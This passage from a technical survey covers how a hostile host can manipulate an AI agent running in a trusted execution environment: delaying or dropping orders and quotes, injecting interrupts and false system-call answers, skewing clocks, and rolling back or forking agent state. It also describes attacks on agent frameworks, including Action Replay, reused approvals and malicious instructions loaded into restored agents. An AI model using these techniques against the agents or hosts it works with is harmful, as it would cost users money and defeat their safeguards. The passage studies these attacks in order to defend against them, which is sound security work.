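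The same team found a simpler gap in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Its ordinary web interface requires a request number for any operation that changes a purchase, but its version for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools, makes the number optional. In a third case, which the team reproduced, a server accepted a payment but failed to deliver what the client had bought. A client that started again paid twice, while one that retried with its original proof of payment paid once.

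*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a standard way for web requests to carry an idempotency key, a value that lets the server recognise a repeated request. The proposal is still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, so for now the agent's developer has to check how each bank and shop handles repeated requests.

### Holding an order until it loses money

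Delay can cost an agent money even if no order executes twice. Suppose a trading agent runs in a TEE, and the host knows that the agent only buys. The exchange fills orders at their stated price. When a share is worth 50 dollars, the agent signs an order to buy one at that price, with no expiry. Shortly afterwards, the share's value moves to 49 or 51 dollars with equal chance.

An honest host forwards the order at once. The agent pays 50 dollars for a share that will be worth 49 or 51, so its average gain is

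½ × (49 − 50) + ½ × (51 − 50) = 0

A hostile host waits for the price to move. If the value falls to 49, it forwards the order, and the agent pays 50 dollars for a share worth 49. If the value rises to 51, it drops the order. The average is now

½ × (49 − 50) + ½ × 0 = −0.50

The agent loses an average of 50 cents a share, or 500 dollars on an order for 1,000 shares. The host only needs to know the public price and that a message to the exchange is probably an order. If the host or a partner is the seller, that seller gains what the agent loses. The order is genuine and within the agent's rules, and a request number wouldn't prevent the loss, because the order executes only once.

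The agent's loss from a delay depends on how the price is set. On a busy exchange, an order to buy at up to 50 dollars would usually fill at about 49 once other sellers had lowered their prices, so the agent would lose little. The risk is greatest when the order fixes the price or there is only one seller.

The agent can limit the loss from a delayed order by including an expiry time in the signed order, so that the exchange rejects it if it arrives later. The exchange has to check the expiry against its own clock because, even if the agent's clock is reliable, the host can hold the order after the agent last checks the time.

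The host can still wait until just before the expiry, so the agent's average loss is half the average price move in that window. If prices wander at random, the average move grows with the square root of time, so cutting the window to a hundredth cuts the loss only to a tenth. For example, if the average move is one dollar over an hour, it is about 10 cents over 36 seconds, and the average loss falls from 50 cents to about 5. A very short window also makes the exchange reject honest orders delayed by ordinary congestion. The expiry protects the agent from bad trades, but it can't ensure that the agent trades at all, because the host can still drop every order.

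Putting an expiry time on a payment order also helps when the bank's reply is lost. Li's proof that checking can fail applies only when there is no known limit on how late an order might execute. If the bank rejects expired orders, the agent can wait until the order has expired and the bank's records are up to date, then ask whether the payment went through and safely retry if it did not. The host cannot forge the bank's answer, although it can still block it.

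### A cancellation that never arrives

The trading agent could try to cancel its order when the price falls, but the cancellation would have to pass through the same host. An owner who wants to withdraw an agent's authority may face the same problem. *AESP* promises that the owner can freeze any agent at any time, but if the agent runs on a hostile host and the instruction has to reach it there, the host can discard the instruction. The agent's code is intact and works correctly, but the agent keeps spending under a cancelled permission because it never received the cancellation.

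The owner's best response is to cancel the permission at the service that accepts it. If the purchasing agent's user tells the bank directly, from a laptop whose connection does not go through the host, the bank will refuse the agent's next payment even if the agent has not received the cancellation. This works less well if many services accept the permission, because the user has to contact each one. It fails if a service accepts any correctly signed permission without checking for cancellations, or if the service receives cancellations only through the host.

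Short-lived permissions let the user withdraw authority without a cancellation having to arrive. The user grants the agent an hour's authority, keeps renewing it, and stops when they want to withdraw it. The host cannot forge a renewal. The bank, or whoever else accepts the permission, should check the expiry for the same reason that the exchange should check an order's expiry. Some protocols already support this. According to Jiang and colleagues, a payment token in the Agentic Commerce Protocol expires and is limited to a certain amount, currency, merchant and checkout session.

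When permissions expire unless renewed, a delayed renewal also stops legitimate work. If each permission lasts for a time L and the user's laptop renews it at intervals of R, the agent can keep its authority for up to L after the user decides to stop it. If the connection fails just before a renewal is due, the agent can keep working for only L − R. With one-hour permissions renewed every 10 minutes, the agent can work through a 50-minute fault, but withdrawn authority can remain usable for an hour. Since L − R is always less than L, a user who wants the agent to keep working through a fault of a given length must accept that withdrawn authority can remain usable for longer than that.

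A hostile host gains little from this, since it could already stop the agent. Most of the harm comes from ordinary faults, such as a laptop that goes to sleep and misses several renewals. For a payment credential, an agent that sometimes stops for no good reason is usually better than one that nobody can stop. The choice is harder for an agent whose work must not be interrupted, such as one that has to make a payment by a legal deadline.

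### Proving what the agent did

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related worry, that hosts may forge or alter an agent's reported decisions. It cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The paper's system, VET ("verifiable execution traces"), attaches a proof to each output so that outsiders can check that it came from the agent.

The agent's developer first publishes an identity document that lists the model, the tools and the method for verifying each one. As the agent works, the host collects a trace, which records each output of the model, each call to a tool and each result. It also collects a proof for every step. A verifier checks these proofs against the identity document and checks that the steps fit together. An output m of agent A counts as authentic if

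there is a valid trace τ of A in which m appears as an output or as an input to a tool

The proof system is sound if a host has only a negligible chance of getting a verifier to accept an output that fails this test. The definition applies to each output separately and does not require every output the agent produces to reach someone.

VET can use a TEE as the source of its proofs, but it concentrates on agents that call a commercial model over the internet. For these, it mainly uses "web proofs", in which a third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the model's provider, so that the host cannot complete the connection alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without seeing its contents, and the host can later reveal chosen parts to a verifier. The verifier does not need to trust the host's hardware but has to trust the notary and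 the model's provider. The alternative is a relay program inside a TEE that attests to what passed through it. The relay sees the conversation unencrypted, so VET recommends it for public data such as share prices.

The relay is much faster than web proofs. In tests with five models, it added at most 18 per cent to the time of a direct request. Web proofs added 16 to 77 per cent to the time taken by the first message of a conversation. The overhead then grew, because every request sends the whole conversation again. By the 32nd message, requests took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as direct ones, and four of the five models exceeded the paper's stated overhead of "typically under 3×". Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep conversations short.

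The team also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which publishes a proof with each trade. A decision took 5.8 seconds with web proofs for the model and 4.2 seconds with the relay. Either delay is acceptable for an agent that trades a few times a day, but if an expiry of a few seconds were counted from before the model decided, the delay would use up most of it.

Grigor and colleagues say of VET, "We do not guarantee liveness", and they assume that the host may suppress, delay or reorder outputs and proofs. VET also does not guarantee freshness, so a host can present an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random numbers to fix this.

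VET authenticates an agent's outputs but does not achieve what the VET paper calls host-independent autonomy. This also requires that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing, suppression or side channels.

Suppose the trading agent in the order example attaches a VET proof to every order. Each order that the host forwards at 49 dollars has a valid proof, because the agent did decide to buy. An auditor who checks the agent's record finds only genuine decisions, nearly all of which lost money, and might reasonably conclude that the agent trades badly. Numbering the orders would reveal gaps once a later order arrived, but not whether the host had caused them.

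## Can the host change the agent's decisions without reading its memory?

In the trading example, the host interfered after the agent had decided. The host can also influence the decision itself. A program's decisions depend partly on its code and stored data, which a TEE protects. They also depend on the answers the program gets from outside, when the processor interrupts it, the order in which its parts run, and its clock. The host has some control over each of these.

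A host that influences a guest's decisions by manipulating its inputs does not violate integrity as Weerasena and colleagues define it, because they compare only runs with the same inputs.

### False answers to system requests

A program relies on system calls to get files, memory and even its own process number from the operating system. In *Iago Attacks*, Checkoway and Shacham (2013) studied what a hostile operating system can do to a program if it can't read or alter the program's memory and can only choose the numbers that system calls return. The attacks are named after the character in *Othello* who ruins his master by lying to him.

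One attack uses the process number. The Apache web server runs as several processes that start with identical random data. To make their random values differ, each process mixes in its process number and the time, which it gets from the operating system. If the operating system gives two processes the same number and time, both produce the same "random" value for an encrypted connection. The operating system can then replay a customer's recorded session to the second process, which accepts it as new. This could repeat a PayPal transfer several times, unless the payment software checks for duplicates.

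Another attack works on any program that uses the standard C function for obtaining memory. When the program requests new memory, the operating system returns the address of memory that the program already uses to track what to do next. Incoming data then overwrites that record, and whoever supplied the data controls the program. Checkoway and Shacham used a version of this attack to make an OpenSSL server print its private key. They ran these attacks on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel and do not claim to have broken any particular protection system.

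The defence is to check every value that crosses the boundary, for example by rejecting "fresh" memory that overlaps memory the program already uses. *Emilia* (Cui, Zhao and Lie, 2021) measured how much of this checking ordinary software lacks by feeding false answers to 17 popular programs and looking for crashes. It found 51 places where a false answer could corrupt memory. A simple check on one answer at a time would deal with 82.4 per cent of them, and the rest are best fixed in the program's own code. Of six existing layers and applications that pass system calls out of a TEE, most lacked some or all of the necessary checks.

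These figures probably understate the problem. The tool followed only one path through each program. It also looked only for memory corruption, so it would have missed the Apache weakness, which doesn't cause a crash. Checkoway and Shacham concluded that software for untrusted operating systems has to be designed for that purpose, which is a problem for anyone who moves an existing agent into an enclave unchanged.

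A CVM avoids much of this, because its operating system is inside the protected area and the agent's system calls stay there. But the operating system still has to request some information from the hypervisor. On SEV-SNP, as Asad and colleagues explain, the operating system compares the hypervisor's description of the processor with a list in the measured launch image, and treats a mismatch as fatal. It copies each answer into private memory before relying on it, so the hypervisor can't change the answer after the check. Sequence numbers let it detect some repeated answers.

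Answers from disks and networks are harder to check, because almost any answer could be true. Encryption lets the agent detect a forged reply from a shop, but it doesn't help the agent check whether the host is telling the truth when it reports that no reply has come.

### Injected interrupts

When an interrupt arrives, the processor suspends its current work and runs code called a handler. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a hypervisor could attack a protected guest through the guest's own handlers.

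Older Linux programs make system calls by raising interrupt number 128. The handler reads a number from one of the processor's registers, carries out the corresponding call and puts the result in the same register. It does not check that the program raised the interrupt. In the attack, the hypervisor raised it just after a login program had put zero in that register to mean "wrong password". The handler replaced the zero with an error code, and the login program treated any nonzero value as success.

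The team tried all 256 interrupt numbers. On AMD SEV-SNP, every one reached the guest, and 12 could change what a program did. Intel TDX blocked most of the dangerous ones, and only number 128 had a noticeable effect. The attack gave the hypervisor administrator access on both platforms, but the evidence is stronger for AMD, where an attack on sudo, the standard Linux tool for granting administrator rights, worked every time against unmodified software. On TDX, the team altered the victim so that it waited for the interrupt, which demonstrates the flaw but not that an attacker could time the interrupt correctly.

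On AMD, fake arithmetic errors also changed the results of statistical and text analysis. Some programs handle such an error by substituting a placeholder and continuing, so a fake error can replace a correct number. An agent that ranked prices with similar code could choose the wrong shop. Against one of the test programs, the attack succeeded 41.6 per cent of the time on average.

*WeSee* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, attacked an exception that AMD had introduced to protect guests. The processor raises it inside a SEV-SNP guest when the guest needs the hypervisor's help with an instruction. The guest's handler copies only the necessary values into a page shared with the hypervisor, then copies the answer back. The hypervisor could fake this exception and give a false reason for it. Linux checked the values in the hypervisor's answer, as a defence against Iago attacks, but did not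 check that the guest had executed an instruction that needed help. The handler therefore copied secrets out and the attacker's data in. The team extracted a web server's encryption keys, disabled a firewall and opened an administrator's command line.

*SmashEx* (2021) describes a related weakness in SGX enclaves. An exception that arrives while an enclave is exchanging data with the operating system can corrupt the enclave's memory and let the attacker take over its execution.

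Linux developers blocked the attack that uses interrupt 128 on both platforms. AMD guests now disable the old kind of system call by default, and TDX guests reject the interrupt if it comes from outside the guest. The fake arithmetic errors were harder to stop, and AMD guests still had no fix for them in March 2024. To recognise a fake, the guest's operating system might have to repeat the calculation that supposedly failed.

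AMD offers two optional modes that restrict how a hypervisor delivers interrupts. Asad and colleagues describe these modes as closing the channel. Schlüter and colleagues object that the modes reroute interrupts but don't filter out harmful ones. Both accounts can be true if the guest's software does the filtering, so a mode's presence on a specification sheet isn't enough to show that a guest is safe.

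Current AMD chips have a stronger defence called Secure AVIC. The guest lists the interrupts it will accept from the hypervisor, and the hardware delivers no others. Asad and colleagues say that attacks on the exception used in *WeSee* partly motivated Secure AVIC. In 2026, the remaining risk is therefore greatest on older chips and on machines where the protection is not turned on. Secure AVIC does not stop the host from delaying a permitted interrupt, and it does not address faults in the processor itself, such as the one behind the StackWarp attack.

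### The order in which threads run

Many programs do several things at once by running several threads that share memory. The host's operating system schedules an enclave's threads directly. In a CVM, the hypervisor can pause one virtual processor while another continues, which has much the same effect if the threads are on different virtual processors.

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $700 of its $1,000, and two threads each try to place a $250 order. Each thread checks the total, then records its order.

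1. The first thread reads 700 and approves its order, because 700 + 250 = 950.
2. The host pauses the first thread before it records the order.
3. The second thread also reads 700, approves its order and records it.
4. The host lets the first thread continue, and the agent has now committed 1,200 dollars.

With an honest host, the gap between the check and the record might last a millionth of a second, and the mistake might never show up in testing. The AsyncShock attack (2016) showed that a host can reliably exploit such mistakes in SGX enclaves by interrupting threads at chosen moments. *SmashEx* points out that the attack relies on a bug in how the threads coordinate. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second thread wait until the first has checked and recorded its order. The host can still pause the first thread while that thread holds the lock. The second thread then waits indefinitely,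 but the agent does not overspend.

Some machine-learning software leaves out such locks on purpose. During training, each thread reads the model's current parameters, calculates a correction from some examples and applies it. Making the threads wait for one another is slow, so in asynchronous training they update the shared model without coordinating (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020, *Game of Threads*). This usually works if each correction is applied soon after the thread calculates it.

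A host can make a model worse during training by delaying a correction. Suppose a model consists of a single number whose correct value is 0, and each correction moves it halfway there. The number starts at 8, and one thread calculates a correction of −4. The host pauses that thread while others bring the number down to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5. When the host releases the first thread, its old correction takes the number to −3.5. The model is now seven times as far from the correct value as it was before the late correction, although the host changed neither the training data nor the code.

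*Game of Threads* shows that scheduling alone can reduce a model's accuracy or bias it towards a label the attacker chooses. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. When tested on validation pictures held out from training, a model trained without interference assigned each label to about 10 per cent of them. A model trained under attack assigned the attacker's label to up to about 40 per cent, depending on the settings. At that rate, roughly three pictures in ten must have wrongly received that label.

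The purchasing agent uses a finished model, so this attack would not affect it unless it also trained the model on the host. An owner who does train there can make the threads wait for one another, but this slows training and would let the host hold up the whole run by pausing one thread.

### Who supplies the time

A computer usually keeps time by combining a hardware counter, which measures how long the machine has been on, with the date and time from a network server. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on clocks, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) explain that processors let the hypervisor add an offset to the counter that a guest sees. This helps it run several virtual machines, but a hostile hypervisor can use the offset to move a guest's clock backwards or forwards.

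The host can also interfere with how an enclave tells time. Early versions of SGX had a trusted time function, but the operating system could delay its answers. Newer versions let the enclave read the processor's counter directly, though Nasrullah and Anwar warn that the operating system can still tamper with the counter. On SEV-SNP, a guest without the secure counter may have to ask the hypervisor for the reading and accept the value it returns.

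The secure counters on AMD and Intel CVMs close this gap, so the agent can measure how much time has passed. They do not tell it the date. For that, it has to ask a time server over the host's network. A signature on the reply proves what the server's clock showed when it answered, but not how long the reply then took to arrive. The Network Time Protocol, the most common method, assumes that the request and the reply took equally long:

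estimated time now = time in the server's reply + half of the round trip

Suppose the agent sends a request at 11:50 and the server answers at once, but the host holds the reply until 12:20. The round trip took 30 minutes, so the agent estimates that it is 12:05. Its clock is 15 minutes slow, so a permission that expired at 12:10 still looks valid.

A secure counter limits the damage by measuring the round trip, which took 30 minutes. The server answered at 11:50, at some point during that interval, so the true time must be between 11:50 and 12:20. If the agent uses 12:20 to check expiry, it will correctly treat the permission as expired. Without a secure counter, the host could also falsify the length of the round trip, and the agent might conclude that it was still 11:50.

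The agent could instead reject any reply that takes more than a second, which would keep its clock accurate to within half a second. But the host could delay every reply by two seconds, so the agent would never set its clock. If the agent already has the right time, it can continue for a while on the counter alone. Nasrullah and Anwar report that cheap quartz crystals drift by up to several minutes a day and the best ones by a few seconds a day.

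### Two missing quotes

Checking answers, filtering interrupts, and using locks and a secure counter would protect the purchasing agent from most of this interference, but the host could still choose which true information reaches the agent.

Suppose the agent asks three shops for the price of a printer. Shop A quotes 400 dollars, B quotes 430 and C quotes 520. Each shop signs its quote and includes a random number from the agent's request, so the host can't forge a quote or substitute an old one. The host wants C to get the sale. It can't read the quotes, but it can see which shop each message comes from, so it drops the messages from A and B. The agent waits a minute, then picks the cheapest quote it has received, which is C's. The user pays 120 dollars more than A's price, even though the purchase is within the 1,000-dollar limit and the agent's code worked exactly as written.

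The signatures do not help because the agent checks each one separately. C's signature proves that C sent the 520-dollar quote, but not whether A and B replied. With three quotes, the host can deliver any of eight combinations, including none, and every quote that arrives will pass its check. The host can make any of the three shops win by dropping all the cheaper quotes.

Security analyses often treat suppressed messages only as a threat to availability. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), for example, assumes that the host can suppress messages but excludes denial of service because it does not affect the system's security goals. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) also excludes denial of service, but warns that delaying a program can affect integrity. As the printer purchase shows, if an agent acts on whatever has arrived, a host can change what it does by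 blocking some of its messages.

The agent needs a way to tell whether anything is missing. If it contacts three named shops, it can count the replies. If it asks a price-comparison service for offers, it may not know how many to expect, so the service should number them and sign the total, as in "offer 3 of 10". Without the total, the agent could detect a gap in the middle but not the loss of the last few offers. An encrypted connection already lets the agent detect missing messages on that connection, but not that the host blocked a separate connection to another shop.

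Once the agent knows that quotes are missing, it needs a rule for whether to go ahead. Suppose it asks n shops and requires at least k quotes. The host can drop at most n − k quotes without stopping the purchase, so the agent pays at most the (n − k + 1)th lowest price. A larger k lowers this worst-case price but makes ordinary faults more likely to stop the purchase. The last column of the table assumes that the host is honest and that each shop independently fails to answer 5 per cent of the time.

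| Quotes required | Highest price the host can make the agent pay | Purchases blocked by ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 520 dollars | 0.01 per cent |
| 2 of 3 | 430 dollars | 0.7 per cent |
| 3 of 3 | 400 dollars | 14 per cent |

For a printer, requiring two of the three quotes seems a reasonable compromise, because it removes most of the possible overcharge and rarely blocks an honest purchase. If the prices might differ by thousands of dollars, it would make more sense to require all three and accept the delays. A stricter rule does not give a hostile host any new power to stop the purchase, since the host could already do that.

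The rule works only if the shops are independent and the host cannot influence which ones the agent asks. If C's owner also runs B, both shops can quote 520 dollars, and the host only has to drop A's quote. If the agent finds shops through a web search, the host can block one search engine and leave another that favours C. The list of shops is safer if the user supplies it or the developer includes it in the measured code.

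The host keeps some influence even if the agent insists on all three quotes. If prices change daily and the agent tries again each day, the host can block a quote every day until C is the cheapest. The user then pays the lowest price available that day, but C gets the order and the printer may arrive weeks late. The agent can make this easier to spot by including its count of failed attempts in the payment reference. The host can't remove the count without also blocking the payment that C wants, so the user will see it on the bank statement. An unreliable network could also produce a high count, but if runs of failures kept ending in a sale for C, the user would have good reason to move the agent elsewhere.

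## Can the host rewind, copy or rerun the agent?

To win the printer sale for shop C, the host had to block quotes day after day until C was the cheapest. It could win the sale sooner by returning the agent to an earlier state and letting it choose again. While the agent is running, SEV-SNP prevents the host from replacing its private memory with an older copy, unless the attacker has fitted a special device to the memory hardware. But a restart clears that memory, and the agent then has to continue from whatever record the host's disk supplies.

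### A valid record can be an old one

A sealed record consists of encrypted contents and a tag that nobody can compute without the key:

tag = MAC(key, encrypted contents)

where MAC stands for message authentication code. An SGX enclave cannot detect that a record is old, as Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) explain in *ROTE*, because the processor holds no persistent state from one run of the enclave to the next. A date inside the record would not settle the matter, since an old record is the right one if the agent has bought nothing in the meantime.

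A rollback of the purchasing agent could go like this:

1. The agent saves a record that says it has spent nothing, and the host keeps a copy.
2. The agent spends 900 dollars and saves a new record that says so.
3. The host stops the agent, puts the old record back on the disk and starts the agent again.
4. The old record passes its check. The agent finds 1,000 dollars available and spends another 900.

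The total is now 1,800 dollars, and each further rollback can add 900. The agent's code checked the limit correctly before every payment.

The host can also fork the agent by starting a second copy from the same record while the first is still running. Both copies run the measured code, so both pass attestation, and on the same chip both can obtain the key that unseals the record. Each then has the full 1,000 dollars to spend. Matetic and colleagues point out that a host could also send updates to one copy and questions to the other. A user who asked how much the agent had spent might then be told it had spent nothing, even though the other copy had made purchases.

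If the bank enforces the limit, neither trick gets past it, because the host cannot rewind the bank's records. But the bank won't know that the user wanted only one printer, so it may allow a second purchase. A user could block forks by sending the credential by hand at every start and never letting the agent seal it to disk, but then the agent could not restart unattended.

### A restored model may write a different request

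A request number stops a bank from paying the same order twice, but the host can restore a record from before the agent created the number. An ordinary program restarted with the same record and inputs will often send exactly the same request again, and a service can recognise the repeat. An agent that runs on a language model may word the request differently, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences on a GPU can change the text.

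*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks of this kind on agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's steps and saves its progress. Many can return an agent to a checkpoint, an earlier saved state. In one attack, called Action Replay, an agent pays Bob 500 dollars and then asks a service Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, the model makes up a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob again.

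The team tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code running on the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs with a restore produced a second payment, and none of the 10 without one did. This is a small test of one model, but the team also surveyed 12 frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale actions in all of them. None ensures that an action happens exactly once.

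The other attack, Authority Resurrection, reuses a one-time approval. An employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager approves. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still holds the approval and has no record of using it. Both attempts worked when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server also kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

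ACRFence is a proposed defence that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If only details such as the reference number or the time had changed, ACRFence would return the recorded answer without acting again, which the paper calls replay. If the recipient or another important part had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. The paper calls this a fork, though unlike a host's second copy it is not secret. ACRFence would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a spent credential. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be fooled.

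### Restored states that no longer fit

Even a faithful restore can put the agent in a situation that never existed. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, restored each of the 1,735 runs from a randomly chosen checkpoint, and looked for five kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong after the restore | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | A note that a file is valid survives, but the file reverts to an unchecked version | 67.2 per cent |
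| Parts saved at different moments contradict each other | The conversation reports passed tests, but the program files predate the repair | 28.2 per cent |
| The outside world has changed | A list of current employees includes someone who has left | 11.4 per cent |
| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests misses a fault that the first selection found | 67.7 per cent |
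| The restored record lacks an outside action | The agent requests a second password, and the first stays valid with nobody tracking it | 2.3 per cent |

The study counts a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome. This is a broad test, so the high figures don't mean that two-thirds of agents are open to attack. However, the team sampled 30 of the failures and built an attack on each, using malicious instructions loaded into the agent, and all 30 attacks worked. The 2.3 per cent figure is probably too low for a purchasing agent, because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on the outside world.

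Three longer attacks show what such failures can do:

- **Hermes**, a general-purpose agent, removed malware from a program and checked the cleaned version. A restore brought the malware back but left the passed check in the agent's notes, and the agent released the infected program.
- **Cline**, a coding agent, set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox and then switched to a real one for a harmless check. After a restore it repeated the forwarding step, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected.
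- **LangGraph** saved its progress only after both the payment and the receipt check had finished. An attacker made the receipt check fail, and the agent paid twice on one approval.

Neither paper tests TEEs. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter checkpoints, and both papers rely on the framework's own restore function. A TEE's host has less influence than the papers' attackers in that it can't read the agent's notes or type instructions into its conversation, but more in that it can cut the power at any moment and present any old checkpoint that still passes verification. The host could make the LangGraph agent pay twice by stopping it just after the payment left the machine, even if the receipt service were honest.

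Changing the order of the steps changes the kind of error but doesn't remove this problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows with an outside action and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 of them, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery failed in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. For a payment, saving first is better, because missing a printer order costs less than buying a second printer, and the user can order again.

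### Tickets and version numbers

A simple program can refuse a stale action even if the model does not recognise it as stale. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by giving them genuine tool results at the wrong time or for the wrong task, such as an approval to share one file while the agent was handling another. Across eight models and three frameworks, an average of 65 per cent of cases ended in a wrong lasting change. Claude Opus 5 failed in 2 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 97 per cent.

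The instructions may have raised these rates. In one email case, printed in full in the paper, the user tells the agent that it may act on any approved item it can already see while its own check is still running. An agent that did this would more or less be following instructions. The results for the defences are more useful because they don't depend on how easily the model is misled.

One defence attaches a one-use ticket to each result. Any action that changes something must come with an unused ticket from the current session. Another defence gives each object a version number, which rises whenever someone revokes, completes or cancels something that concerns the object. The program that passes on the agent's requests accepts an action only if the result it is based on carries the object's current version number.

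Zhi and colleagues tested both defences on GPT-5.5 in five settings, with 10 trials per setting. Without a defence, 70 to 100 per cent of trials ended in a wrong change. Either defence prevented every wrong change and blocked no legitimate action afterwards. The model still attempted the wrong action in at least 80 per cent of the defended trials, but the program blocked it each time. A simpler check, which compared only the object's name, failed in all 10 trials where the agent repeated a completed action, because the object was the same both times.

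In those tests, the list of used tickets and the current version numbers survived the replay, but they might not on a hostile host. If the program keeps its list on the host's disk, the host can rewind the list together with the agent, making a used ticket valid again. ACRFence's log would have the same weakness. Each of these defences needs at least one small piece of data that the host cannot rewind.

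### Counters that only go up

The traditional way to detect a rewind is a monotonic counter, a number in trusted hardware that software can raise but never lower. To save its state, the agent raises the counter from 6 to 7 and then writes a record marked 7. When it restarts, it reads the counter and accepts only a record with the same number, so it refuses record 6 if the host supplies it.

The counter stops a fork only if the agent raises it before every payment. Suppose two copies have loaded record 6. The first copy raises the counter and gets 7, as expected. The second raises it and gets 8 instead of 7, so it can tell that another copy has been active, and it halts. If the copies checked the counter only at start-up, both would pass and could spend.

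Hardware counters are slow and wear out. On SGX machines, Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 milliseconds to increment the counter and 60 to 140 to read it. The memory that stores the counter failed after about 1.05 million writes, which would take three days at four writes a second or two years at one a minute. For the TPM, a separate security chip found in many computers, Niu, Peng and Zhang (2022) report 97 milliseconds per update and a lifetime of 0.3 to 1.4 million writes. An agent that increments the counter only when it buys something could ignore these limits, but one that does so every 10 seconds, each time it saves, would wear out the SGX counter in about four months.

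Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing a battery on the motherboard deletes every SGX counter. The agent should treat a missing counter as a failure, because if it assumed it was starting for the first time, it would give itself a new 1,000-dollar limit.

### A crash at the wrong moment

Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne* sets two requirements for a protected program that has to survive crashes. The program must never accept an old state as the latest, and it must recover its last saved state unless it detects tampering, in which case it stops. A plain counter can fail the recovery requirement without any attack. If the power fails after the counter reaches 7 but before record 7 is on the disk, the newest record is still 6, and the agent will refuse it at every restart.

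Writing the record before raising the counter avoids this problem but lets a hostile host swap one record for another. Suppose the counter is at 6 and the agent writes a record 7 showing 100 dollars spent. The host crashes the agent before the counter moves and restarts it from record 6. This time the model chooses differently, and the agent writes a record 7 showing 900 dollars spent, raises the counter and pays. Both versions of record 7 now match the counter, so the host can restart the agent from the one showing 100 dollars.

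A solution from 2011, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, replaces the number with a short fingerprint of every request the program has ever received:

new fingerprint = hash(old fingerprint, new request)

The procedure has four steps:

1. The host's software saves the latest record and the new request to disk.
2. The protected program checks that the record matches the fingerprint in trusted memory, then updates the fingerprint to include the new request.
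3. The program carries out the request and returns its answer with a new encrypted record.
4. If the machine crashes after step 2, the program accepts the older record only together with the same request.

The program must be deterministic, so that the same record and request always give the same answer. An honest host can then recover from a crash, and a hostile one gains nothing by causing one, because it gets the same answer again. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request. A faster version cut this by 17 milliseconds and wrote to the security chip's permanent memory only twice per boot, but it needed a backup power supply. In a companion report, Douceur, Lorch and colleagues (2011) proved Memoir's safety in 5,816 machine-checked steps. They did not prove liveness, and the design does not address denial of service.

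Zheng and colleagues object that rollback protection for TEEs assumes deterministic programs, which language models are not. A developer can partly address this by splitting the agent so that a small deterministic program holds the payment key and the spending record, and treats each reply from the model as a request. The spending limit then survives any crash, but the host can still rerun the model before its reply reaches the small program, so the model's choice does not have the same protection.

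### Counters on other machines

*ROTE* avoids the slow, fragile hardware counter by having several machines hold each other's counters in ordinary enclave memory. An update takes four steps:

1. The agent asks a service enclave on its own machine to raise its counter.
2. The service enclave signs the new value and sends it to its counterparts on the other machines, which store it and echo it back.
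3. The service enclave returns each echo to its sender, which checks that it still holds the same value and confirms. This second exchange guards against a rival copy that has changed the value in the meantime.
4. After enough confirmations, the agent treats the new state as saved.

After a restart, the service enclave asks the group for the counter and takes the highest value. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

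machines, where f is the number the attacker may have broken into and u is the number that may be unreachable. With one of each, the group needs four machines, and three must confirm every update. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, of which at most one is compromised, so an honest machine with the latest value always takes part.

Updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but machines on one local network usually belong to one operator. According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to break *ROTE*'s integrity is to reset every machine in the group to its initial state, which a company that owns all of them can do. The purchasing agent's user would want at least some of the machines to belong to somebody else, but updates took hundreds of milliseconds or more in groups spread over distant sites.

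Nimble, a later design for cloud services by Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023), uses ordinary storage to hold a ledger to which programs can only add entries. A few small programs in TEEs keep a fingerprint of the latest entry. When the agent saves, it adds a fingerprint of its new state to the ledger, and a majority of the small programs sign the addition. When the agent restarts, it asks these programs for the latest entry, sending a fresh random number so that an old reply can't be reused, and compares their signed reply with the record on disk.

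Requests to Nimble took under 3.2 milliseconds with storage in memory and about 30 milliseconds with Microsoft's Azure Table storage. Neither delay would matter for an agent whose model takes seconds to answer. Nimble keeps working if a minority of the small programs crash, and the cloud provider can replace the machines that run them without weakening the protection.

Some applications can do without a trusted counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) relies on the program's clients to store enough of its history to detect a contradiction. The user's laptop could do this for the purchasing agent by keeping a fingerprint of the last state the agent reported. But the laptop can detect a rollback only when it next hears from the agent, which may already have spent the money.

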